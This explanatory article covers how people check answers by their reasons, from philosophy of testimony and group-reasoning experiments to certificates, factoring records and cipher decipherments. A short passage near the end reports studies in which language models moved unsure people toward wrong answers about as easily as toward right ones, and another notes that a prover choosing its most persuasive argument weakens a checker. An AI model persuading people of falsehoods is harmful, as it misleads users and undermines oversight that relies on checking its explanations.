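# Accepting an answer by checking its reasoning: when an expert's or a machine's explanation is enough

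## What it means to check an answer by its reasons

People often have to decide whether to accept an answer they could not have found themselves, such as a doctor's diagnosis or an engineer's account of why a bridge fell. The *checker* is the person or program deciding, and the *explanation* is the reasons given with the answer, such as an argument, a proof, quotations or worked steps. Sometimes the explanation is enough, meaning that the checker follows it, sees that the answer is right and could defend it to someone else, but sometimes the checker only feels that this has happened.

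Philosophers have treated checking an answer by its reasons as a question about testimony, and psychologists as one about how groups solve problems. In mathematics and computer science, it is a question about proof.

### Testimony, argument and structure

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave students in Paris a small arithmetic problem that is enough to distinguish three grounds for accepting an answer. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is a dollar higher than the ball's. What is the price of the ball? Many people first think of ten cents, but the right answer is five.

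Suppose a friend who is good at arithmetic says "five cents". A checker who believes it because the friend is usually right relies on *testimony*, meaning grounds that rest on the speaker's reliability and not on reasons the hearer has checked. Suppose the friend then adds an argument: if the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The checker can follow each step and relies much less on the friend's record. The checker can also ignore both the friend and the algebra and put the number back into the problem. A ball at $0.05 and a bat at $1.05 differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10, so the structure of the answer itself shows that it is right, whether the friend calculated it or guessed.

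Most people's knowledge of history and science rests on testimony, and philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe it. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot themselves rest ultimately on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. On the reductionist view, it is hard to see why a traveller would be justified in following a stranger's directions to a hotel, while the non-reductionist view seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger. When an answer is difficult and a mistake would have serious consequences, the reductionist requirement seems more sensible, and in practice it means asking for a track record.

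The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an expert's word replaces the hearer's other reasons instead of adding to them. Critics reply that it is one very strong reason to be weighed with the rest. The dispute matters when someone partly follows an expert's argument and finds a step that looks wrong, because if the expert's word replaces all other reasons, that doubt carries no weight.

Whether a machine can testify is also contested. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people already treat AI outputs as testimony in many domains, since they evaluate the outputs for truth, challenge them and cite them as sources. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) disagrees, arguing that readers care about the mental elements that produce a person's words, and that the text of a large language model (LLM), as of 2025, is not produced by such elements. This dispute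 matters little for accepting answers, because a program with a long record of right answers gives its user the same sort of grounds as a reliable speaker does. In both cases the user trusts the source and has checked no reasons.

Authority counts for less once the hearer has followed an argument, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explained why in terms of probability. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a bare assertion about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist more. But if both go on to present full technical cases of equal quality, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. Expert belief is evidence of truth only by way of the arguments that moved the expert, so that

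P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument),

where the bar reads "given". The essay compares a pavement that is slippery when a sprinkler runs. Nightfall makes it somewhat more likely that the sprinkler is on, but to someone who already knows that it is on, the hour adds nothing.

The equation holds only for a hearer who can process the argument. Anyone else who believes a technical argument is relying on testimony. Yudkowsky also grants that some reliance on authority always remains, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because judging a single inference may take decades of experience. One reader of the essay replied that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, pointed to popular cranks who win debates before audiences that wrongly believe they can follow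 the technical points. The second objection is more damaging, because a checker who overrates her own understanding gets no signal that she has done so.

Much of this difficulty is avoided when the answer has a structure that can be checked. For example, it can be very hard to find a route through a network of points and lines that visits every point exactly once. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) describes a method in which a mathematician represents the network with strands of DNA, mixes them in a test tube and selects any long strand that contains every point. If one remains, she reads the route off it, and anyone can then confirm the route by tracing it, with no knowledge of DNA. Computer scientists call such information a *certificate* because it lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it. If no strand remains, it is very probable that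 no route exists, but the method supplies no comparable certificate for that claim.

Easwaran focuses mainly on arguments, and calls a proof *transferable* if an expert in the field can come to believe its conclusion by considering its steps alone. He thinks the record of a randomised test is not transferable, because the reader must also know that the choices really were random. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disagrees, holding that such arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, describes a transferable proof as one that readers can accept without relying on the author's testimony, but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

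The test is useful outside mathematics, whoever is right about mathematics itself. An explanation that cites a laboratory result, or a computer run that nobody has repeated, is part argument and part testimony. A checker may follow every inference in it and still have taken the result on trust. Even when a formal proof is written out so fully that a program can check every step by fixed rules, the reader still has to trust the program.

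### Right answers and valid arguments

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, so a valid argument with a false premise can end in a wrong answer. One justification that Trouche and colleagues collected for the bat-and-ball problem was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost ten cents. The inference is valid, but the first premise is wrong because in the problem the bat costs $1 more than the ball, not $1. A checker who asks only whether each step follows from the last will accept this argument.

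An answer can also be right without good reasons behind it. People who answer a multiple-choice question at random will sometimes pick the right option, but we shouldn't expect them to convince others of it. To guard against this, Trouche and colleagues had participants write in their own answers in one experiment. In later ones, the researchers read the participants' justifications and counted an answer as correct only if its reasons were correct too.

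*Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that correctness, in the sense that someone could translate the proof into a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. For example, a flawed proof may still contain the idea that settles the question, and readers gain little from a correct proof they cannot follow. A checker who finds a mistake in an argument has lost one reason to believe the answer, but has not shown that the answer is wrong.

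### The four conditions of demonstrability

If one member of a group has the right answer and the others do not, will the group adopt it? The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis took up this question in 1986. Their term *demonstrability* refers to the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right, and they gave four conditions for it:

1. The members of the group share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or a common language.
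2. They have enough information to settle the question within that system.
3. The members who do not have the right answer are able to recognise it when someone shows it to them.
4. The member who does have it has the ability, the motivation and the time to show it.

The bat-and-ball problem meets all four conditions among adults who can add. Any one condition can fail while the others hold. Two doctors from different medical traditions may lack a shared system, and two historians may share one but lack the documents. A junior employee may meet the other conditions but have no reason to contradict her manager.

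According to *The more the merrier?*, people who failed to solve a problem of high demonstrability are still likely to recognise a correct solution, and a group tends to converge on the truth if even one member finds it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and most groups follow it when they discuss a short riddle about who is married. On a problem of low demonstrability, the majority may hear the right answer and not adopt it. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, a lone member can correct a mistaken majority when a shared conceptual system allows a conclusive demonstration, and the strength of the argument predicts success, not the speaker's confidence.

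A demonstration can be made without words. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, describes one by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman compressed a piece of the rubber from the booster rockets' O-ring seals and put it in ice water. The rubber stayed compressed for a time, which made it plain that the seal could not work in the cold. The other commissioners could see this without expertise in rubber, as long as they knew what a seal is for. However, the demonstration only let them check how the material behaves, and could not establish that this behaviour destroyed the shuttle.

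The four conditions fit a single problem with a single answer best. In *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) argue that the conditions are less suited to standing teams, where expertise varies and the work has many parts, and they recast each condition for such teams. They also developed a questionnaire by asking about 200 people to rate how well 42 statements matched the four conditions and keeping the best 12. About 200 others then used these to rate a team they had worked in. The questionnaire therefore measures how demonstrable the work seemed to those who did it, so a team that had confidently agreed on a wrong answer might well score high.

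All four conditions concern whether a group accepts a right answer, but they don't cover how the same group responds when a member with ability, motivation and time argues for a wrong one.

### What a convincing explanation is worth

Computer scientists describe a *prover*, who supplies an answer with its reasons, and a weaker *verifier*, who checks them. A way of checking has *completeness* to the extent that the verifier accepts right answers when the prover explains them properly. It has *soundness* to the extent that the verifier rejects wrong answers, however well the prover argues for them. (Logicians use "sound" differently, for a single argument that is valid and has true premises.) A useful check needs both properties, because a verifier could achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything.

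Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the two combine. Suppose that 80% of the answers from some source are right, and that the checker finds the explanation convincing for 90% of the right answers. Write *w* for the share of wrong answers whose explanations also convince. Then

P(right | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × *w*).

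Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and 720 of these convince the checker. If *w* is 60%, then 120 of the 200 wrong answers also convince her, and the chance that a convincing answer is right is 720 in 840, or about 0.86. If *w* is 5%, only ten wrong answers convince her, and the chance is 720 in 730, or about 0.99. She may feel equally convinced in both cases, but in the first, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the answer is right only from 0.80 to 0.86, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read.

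How much a convincing explanation should raise the checker's belief depends on the ratio between the rate at which right answers convince her and the rate at which wrong answers do. In the weak case the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, and in the strong case it is 90 to 5, or 18. Raising completeness helps little in the weak case. If every right answer convinced her, her belief would rise only from 0.86 to 0.87. The ratio also determines how much the source's reputation still matters. If a source is right only 20% of the time, a convincing explanation brings her belief to about 0.27 with a ratio of 1.5, and to about 0.82 with a ratio of 18. If wrong answers can never pass the check, as when someone traces a route through a network, a convincing explanation makes her certain whatever she believed before, and argument screens off authority altogether. But if she can sometimes be wrong about an argument,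 she has good reason to keep asking who made it.

High confidence in an answer does not show that anyone has checked it. Easwaran gives the example of a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The holder of a ticket can be nearly sure it will lose without having checked anything about that particular ticket. Likewise, a reader who trusts a good source and accepts its explanation without checking it will usually be right, but only because the source is good.

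The rates also depend on who writes the explanations and why. A checker who accepts 5% of honest mistakes may accept far more wrong answers from a prover who tries ten arguments for each one and presents the most persuasive. This is why the definition of soundness includes the words "however well the prover argues". A study that shows its participants only ordinary mistakes measures something weaker than soundness.

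When someone accepts an answer because of its reasons, it is worth finding out how much more often right answers convince than wrong ones, and how much work the checking takes. Both can be very favourable, as in a test for prime numbers that Easwaran discusses. The test picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing with ten independent picks is below one in a million. Even if the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the number being prime at the start, ten passes would leave a chance of about one in a thousand that it is not prime, and ten more would leave about one in a billion. Human readers can't get the same assurance so easily by rereading an argument, because the readings are not independent, and whatever hid a mistake the first time will probably hide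 it again.

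## A riddle about who is married: a short argument that most groups accept

Paul looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The choices are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

The right answer is "yes", but most people choose "cannot be determined" because the riddle doesn't say whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Linda must be one or the other, so the answer is "yes", even though nobody can tell which of the two pairs makes it true.

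A reader who has followed both cases has checked the answer and no longer needs to trust whoever supplied it. Few people find this argument, but it uses only what an ordinary adult knows. Psychologists can therefore use the riddle to test whether people recognise a good argument that they didn't come up with.

### One printed argument

Trouche and colleagues gave the riddle to 215 people online and asked each for an answer and a reason. Each person then read a short argument against their answer, written by an earlier participant, and could change their mind. At first, 19 people answered "yes" with a correct reason, and 166 answered "cannot be determined" for the usual reason. The researchers left out the other 30, who answered "no" or gave an odd reason for one of the other answers.

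Of the 166, 65 (39%) switched to "yes", and 62 of those could then justify it properly. None of the 19 switched to the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the experiment with five arguments for each side, drawn at random from those participants had written, in case the arguments chosen the first time were unusually good. This time 41 of 83 people (49%) switched to the right answer, and again none of the 20 who had started with the right answer changed it.

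None of these 39 people accepted a wrong answer, which is encouraging, but the group is small. Even if 7% of such people would accept one, a group of 39 would include none of them about 6% of the time. These 39 had also already solved the riddle, whereas the checker who matters most here has not, and might accept a bad argument because it sounds like a good one.

A further control comes closer to testing this. The researchers kept Paul, Linda and Patrick but asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. The correct answer is now "cannot be determined", because Paul is looking at a married person if Linda is married, and nobody is if she isn't. Participants read the same arguments as before, but the argument for "yes" no longer proved anything. Of the 26 who had answered correctly, one (4%) switched. When other participants read the same arguments with the original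 question, 21 of 50 (42%) switched to the right answer.

The argument was therefore about 11 times as likely to change a mind when valid as when invalid. By Bayes' rule, a ratio of 11 would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 92%. However, the lower rate depends on a single person. All 26 also started from an answer that the bad argument contradicted, which gave them a reason to look for the mistake.

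People this good at rejecting other people's bad arguments are much less careful with their own. Of the 215, 166 had talked themselves into the wrong answer. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* explains the difference by proposing that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. People who produce an argument look for support for what they already believe and don't examine it closely. They are demanding when they judge someone else's argument, but objective enough to accept a strong one.

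Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked people to evaluate others' arguments about some reasoning problems, and slipped in one that the participant had written earlier. According to the paper's abstract, more than half of those who took it for someone else's rejected it. However, as *Discover*'s article on the paper points out, about half the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Those participants tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly reflect people who weren't paying much attention to either the problems or their own answers.

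### "Truth wins" in small groups

In a conversation, people can restate an argument and answer objections to it. Trouche and colleagues had 98 students in Neuchâtel try to solve the riddle alone and then discuss it in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 19 (22%) were right alone and 55 (63%) after discussion.

Eleven of the 22 groups analysed had at least one member who had already found the correct answer, and all 11 adopted it, a pattern known as "truth wins". In five of them, one student persuaded companions who had all agreed on a different answer, so majority rule would have left those groups with the wrong answer. Three other groups found the correct answer although none of their members had started with it.

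The perfect score depends partly on which groups the researchers left out. They dropped the groups of two students who had answered "yes" without a proper reason. They also dropped one group that had a correct member and still ended with a different answer, on the grounds that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers or people in civil unions. The researchers considered this defensible. Counting this group as a failure would make the result 11 out of 12, which is hardly worse, but the case shows how the argument can fail. A widower is strictly not married, so the two cases do cover everyone, but the argument only persuades people who read the words that way. This group did not quite meet the condition that members share a system of concepts.

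To test whether the students who agreed with the right answer also understood it, the researchers gave each of them two new problems to solve alone. In one, the students had to decide whether someone without a dog lives directly below someone with one, given that the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. The reasoning is the same as in the riddle, and the answer is again "yes". The other problem looked similar, but its right answer was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong.

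Of the 87 students, 34 (39%) solved both. Of the 55 whose groups had settled on the right answer, 31 solved both. Some of the other 24 may have understood the riddle and made a mistake on the new material, but others had probably gone along with their group, which had been told to reach a consensus. So the 63% who were right after discussion probably include some who accepted the answer because their companions said it was right.

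Discussion worked about as well for 151 French ten-year-olds on two arithmetic problems. One asked how many books are on a shelf if Julie's favourite is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The answer is 76, not 77, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice. The right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 discussions where at least one child had started with it. Children who had met the right answer in discussion later did about as well on a similar problem as those who had heard the experimenter explain it.

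### How the answer spreads through a crowd

A counter-intuitive answer can spread further only if the people it has convinced can convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 students in Lyon, split into 12 groups averaging 19 people. The students sat in a grid and worked on the problem alone for five minutes. In half the groups, they then discussed it with their neighbours, while in the other half they could see their neighbours' answers but had to stay silent.

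On the riddle, the share of right answers rose sharply in the groups that talked and didn't improve in the silent ones. The right answer spread even when very few people started with it, such as two out of 14. But in one talking group, nobody started with the right answer to one of the problems, and the group stayed wrong.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the discussion half of the experiment with visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. On the riddle, the share of right answers rose from 12% to 84% in about 15 minutes. Every group ended with at least 75% right, though none had started above 17%.

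A rumour usually loses detail as it passes from person to person, and an argument might too. To test this, Claidière and colleagues ran online chains of eight generations, in which each person read an argument written by someone in the previous generation. An argument was passed on only if it was complete and its writer had started with the usual wrong answer. The last arguments were about as convincing as the first. People had mostly rebuilt the argument in their own words instead of copying it, and some improved on it. When the researchers showed participants only a fragment, roughly that Linda's marital status makes no difference, 22% of those with the wrong answer switched, compared with 50% for a full argument. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by the fragment then wrote out both cases.

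A simple model by the same researchers shows that good arguments can still remain rare. Suppose that 10% of each generation find the argument alone, and that everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. Let *t* be the chance that someone who hears the sound argument both accepts it and can pass it on. The share *p* who hold it settles where

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*tp*, which gives *p* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*t*).

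If *t* is one half, only about 18% of people end up with the sound argument. If each person hears three arguments instead of one, the share rises to about half, because most people then hear the sound argument at least once.

### Majorities, authority and confidence

People might also accept "yes" because most others do. To test this, Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", and gave no reasons. Nobody changed their mind. When the researchers also gave an argument for each side, 62% of those with the wrong answer switched if the majority supported "yes" and 47% if it did not. The sample was too small to show whether this difference was real.

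Authority had a clearer effect. When the experimenters announced the correct answer without an argument, 39% of participants with the wrong answer accepted it, but only seven of these 22 could fully justify it. When the experimenters added the argument, 78% accepted the answer, and 25 of these 40 could fully justify it. By comparison, 50% switched after reading a full argument from another participant, although that figure comes from a separate experiment.

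Mercier and Sperber (2019) offer one explanation for this gap. They predict that respect for a speaker affects how hard people try to follow an argument, but not what they conclude once they have followed it. They also report that trust in the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated equally strong arguments. The riddle results fit this account fairly well, since about half of those who heard the argument from the experimenters could then give it in full, compared with a third of those who got it in writing from another participant. Still, 15 of the 40 people who accepted the experimenters' answer could not give a complete argument, and some of them were probably taking the experimenters' word for it.

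Confidence is harder to dismiss, because other researchers have found that it sways groups even on mathematical problems. Trouche and colleagues discuss a 1997 study by the psychologists Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson later reported that confidence mattered more than correctness during discussion, and that people who were the only ones with the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it. But in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (Aramovich and Larson 2013) they also found that members who were right were more likely to demonstrate the solution when they were in a minority.

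Trouche and colleagues reply that such studies may have counted lucky guessers as correct, and that guessers are likely to be unsure of their answers. In their own experiments, which guarded against this, confidence mattered much less. In four of the 11 successful groups in Neuchâtel, the most confident member had been wrong. Confidence also did not make people with a wrong answer less likely to switch after reading a printed argument. Among the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

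This is a good answer where guessers are concerned, but it doesn't help the person who understands the problem and says nothing. The researchers also chose their problems as a limiting case in which arguments should matter most, so their results show that people can follow an argument over a confident speaker, but not how often they do.

One of the children's problems shows that a group can keep a confident wrong answer despite hearing a correct argument. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much does he make? He spends €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. But many people say €10, reasoning that he gains €10, loses €10 by buying the stamp back at a higher price, and then gains €10 again. The correct answer prevailed in only eight of 13 groups, and the most confident children often got their way even when they were wrong.

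Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right could show why €20 was correct but not what was wrong with €10, so listeners were left with two plausible arguments for different answers. They also describe another experiment, in which changing the story so that the collector traded two different stamps reduced the usual wrong answer among undergraduates from 46% to 12%.

Relying on confident people does less harm when most people are right. Koriat (2015) notes that groups making a decision lean more heavily on their more confident members. But Koriat (2012) points out that in earlier studies linking confidence with accuracy, the popular answer was also correct, and argues that under some conditions two people should do much worse than one. On the riddle, the popular answer is wrong and people are confident in it. In the first online experiment, the most common confidence rating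 among those who answered incorrectly was the highest on the scale.

### Why many people did not move

Even after reading a sound argument, half or more of the participants usually kept the wrong answer. The most likely reason is the one Mercier gives, that people who remain unconvinced think of counterarguments and nobody is there to answer them. Someone who thinks "but we still don't know about Linda" needs to hear, perhaps more than once, that the answer is the same whether or not she is married, and in a group another member can say so.

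Effort probably matters too. Claidière and colleagues paid their online participants 50 cents each, which gives a person who has already answered little reason to work through someone else's two cases. The quality of the writing may also matter. The five randomly chosen arguments convinced from 33% to 63% of their readers, but each had so few readers that the differences could be chance.

So a reader's rejection of a printed argument is only weak evidence that the argument is bad. If a valid argument convinces 40% of readers and an invalid one convinces 4%, then the odds that an argument is valid are multiplied by 60/96, or about 0.6, when it fails to convince a reader, and by ten when it succeeds.

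### Beyond short puzzles

Results are more mixed on a slightly harder logic problem, the Wason selection task. People see cards with a letter or a number showing and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes 500 online group discussions of this task, with 1,974 participants, collected by Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos. According to *DeliData* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, 21% of the groups finished with as many correct answers as they had started with. In 4%, the group talked someone out of the right answer, which was much rarer than someone switching to it. In 44% of the groups that ended with at least one correct answer, nobody had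 been right at the start, so discussion did more than pass on what one member already knew.

A factual question may have no argument that settles it. Mercier and Claidière asked crowds how many goals were scored at the 2010 football World Cup. Discussion cut the average individual error from 96 to 52 but did not improve the average of each crowd's answers. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon had small groups judge politically relevant facts and found that communication helped when individuals were likely to be wrong and did harm when they were likely to be right.

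When group members cannot easily demonstrate who is right, they may go by who talks most. Littlepage and colleagues (1995), in *An Input-Process-Output Analysis of Influence and Performance in Problem-Solving Groups*, had students discuss how to survive in a desert. Dominant and confident students talked most, regardless of their expertise, and the others tended to see the most talkative students as the experts.

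An argument can also fail because the listener lacks a concept. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem depended on the difference between standard and angular speed, which they had probably never learned, and the arguments for the wrong answer may have been more sensible.

The riddle is also weak evidence about how people with no firm view respond to a persuasive argument for something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which language models, and in one experiment also humans, tried to change people's answers. The models were more persuasive on average when they argued for the truth, but this advantage depended strongly on the listener's confidence. People who were confident and right were hard to mislead, while unsure people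 were about as easy to move towards a wrong answer as a right one.

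## Factored numbers and broken ciphers: answers whose structure confirms them

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of prime numbers. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not prime, but his test did not reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole supplied them at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

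According to a story the mathematician E. T. Bell told decades later, Cole said nothing. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied the two factors next to it, and sat down when the results matched.

To accept Lucas's result, a reader has to understand why his test works and then repeat or trust a long calculation. Cole's audience only had to check a multiplication, which takes 9 × 12 = 108 single-digit products and some adding. Finding the factors is much harder. Someone who tried every prime in turn would need more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller factor.

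### Certificates and the class NP

Cole's factors are a certificate for the claim that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Computer scientists say that a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and itself?" belongs to NP because the factor is the certificate. Checking factors by school multiplication takes about four times as many steps when the number of digits doubles. Finding a factor by trying every possibility takes about ten times as many steps for every two digits added.

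The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November 2026, there were rumours that someone had proved the two classes equal, but nobody had published a proof.

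The definition of NP does not guarantee that a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. As Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, it is usually harder to show that a problem has no solution than that it has one, because a failed search may have stopped too soon. Some "no" answers do have certificates. For example, a computer can take a long time to prove that a large number has no factors other than 1 and itself, but it can produce a record of the proof that others can check quickly.

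A single counterexample can also disprove a claim about infinitely many cases, though no list of examples, however long, could prove it. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which says that every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is 216 characters long, and *the tool is not the author* estimates that a decent mathematician could confirm it in an afternoon.

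### Two factoring records in September 2026

RSA encryption, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, relies on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such products as a challenge. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on social media and wrote that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. Anyone could confirm this with one division, as Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

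Lu's method was much less clear. He said, perhaps as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper. Hall reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, and presumed that he had tried primes at random until one worked. Random guessing can't be the explanation, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a report for the Czech site Root.cz, kjfriedo instead credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs). By 10 September Lu had explained his method, and Lin (2026) was sharing the explanation. The confusion didn't affect the answer, which people could check as soon as Lu posted it.

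On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor the slightly larger RSA-896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the number and both 135-digit factors but no account of the method. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. This check would catch many copying errors, but a fraud could easily choose numbers with suitable endings. Only a genuine pair of factors can pass the full multiplication. It takes 18,225 single-digit products, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, finding the pair took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The record before September, RSA-250, took about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, as Schneier (2020) reported in *RSA-250 Factored*.

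The factors do not show how anyone found them. Someone who had secretly copied the primes in 1991 could have posted the same digits. A bank that wants to know whether its own keys are at risk also needs to learn what method was used and how much computing it took, and it can only do so by relying on testimony or repeating the work. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering of a known method. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers the 2048-bit numbers in common use still out of reach for ordinary computers.

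### How much text confirms a decipherment

When someone claims to have broken a cipher, the evidence is that the proposed key turns the ciphertext into readable language. There is no multiplication to check, as there is with factored numbers. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text is needed before a readable result is convincing.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. Shen and Smith note in *ALICE* that there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Picking one takes log2(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

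A letter picked at random from 26 carries log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English. Of the 2^(4.7*n*) strings of *n* letters, about 2^(1.5*n*) are readable, so a random string has about a 2^(−3.2*n*) chance of being readable.

Suppose that decoding with a wrong key gives a random string. Then the expected number of wrong keys that give readable text is

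2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2*n*) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*).

The expected number of wrong keys that give readable text falls to one when *n* = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*, which is the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy per letter. With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys would give readable text, although many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain and so give the same reading. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key would give readable text is about one in 800 billion.

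The calculation is only approximate, partly because a wrong substitution preserves the pattern of repeated letters, so its output is not really random. But the calculation counts every key. Even a solver who tried all 26! keys and published the most convincing result would be very unlikely to find a false reading of 40 letters. The check is therefore sound in the full sense, even against a prover who picks the best of many attempts, as long as the prover settled on the type of cipher and the language beforehand.

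Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* classifies ciphers by how well others can confirm a solution. Simple substitutions rarely cause lasting disputes, because anyone can try the key on another part of the text. Solutions to short messages with many symbols are harder to confirm. The Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher, for example, probably used several symbols for the same letter. A historian of cryptography proposed a solution to the first half, but experts did not accept it because it used nearly 100 symbols for about 170 characters.

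Shannon's method shows why they were cautious. If each of 100 symbols can stand for any letter, the key contains about 470 bits, and the unicity distance is about 147 letters. A text of 170 letters is only slightly longer. Allowing a choice between two letters at every second symbol, perhaps to excuse misspellings, adds another 85 bits, which is enough to make false solutions likely. In 2020 David Oranchak and two colleagues solved the whole message. Its 340 letters have about 1,090 bits of redundancy, which gives a much larger margin against false solutions. Others tested the solution, and the FBI confirmed it.

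### Ciphers that AI models solved in 2026

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the Cyphral Distich, a cipher that the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart is supposed to have put at the end of a book in 1653. The cipher has two lines of 32 numbers each and comes right after 32 numbered petitions. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, gives the rule that the model found in 44 minutes. The first number in each line goes with the first petition, the second number with the second petition, and so on. Each number gives the position of a word in its petition, and the first letters of these words spell the message. The first line becomes "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second continues "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

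The rule leaves almost no choice about the letters, although one position depends on counting a Latin phrase as a single word. The 64 letters have about 200 bits of redundancy, so even if the model had tried a million rules, which would use up only 20 of those bits, it would have had practically no chance of finding a readable message by accident. The lines also rhyme, and each has 32 letters. A reader with the book can confirm all this in under an hour without knowing any cryptography.

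The model also solved most of a longer cipher by Urquhart, the Cyphral Octastich, with a similar rule that uses pages instead of petitions, though the fit is looser. Of 275 readable positions, 231 lead exactly to the first word on the page that starts with the required letter. The other 44 are off by one to three words, which the model attributed to differences in transcription. Choosing which 44 positions to adjust, and by how much, gives a solver fewer than 300 bits of freedom, but the text has about 880 bits of redundancy, so the reading as a whole is very probably right.

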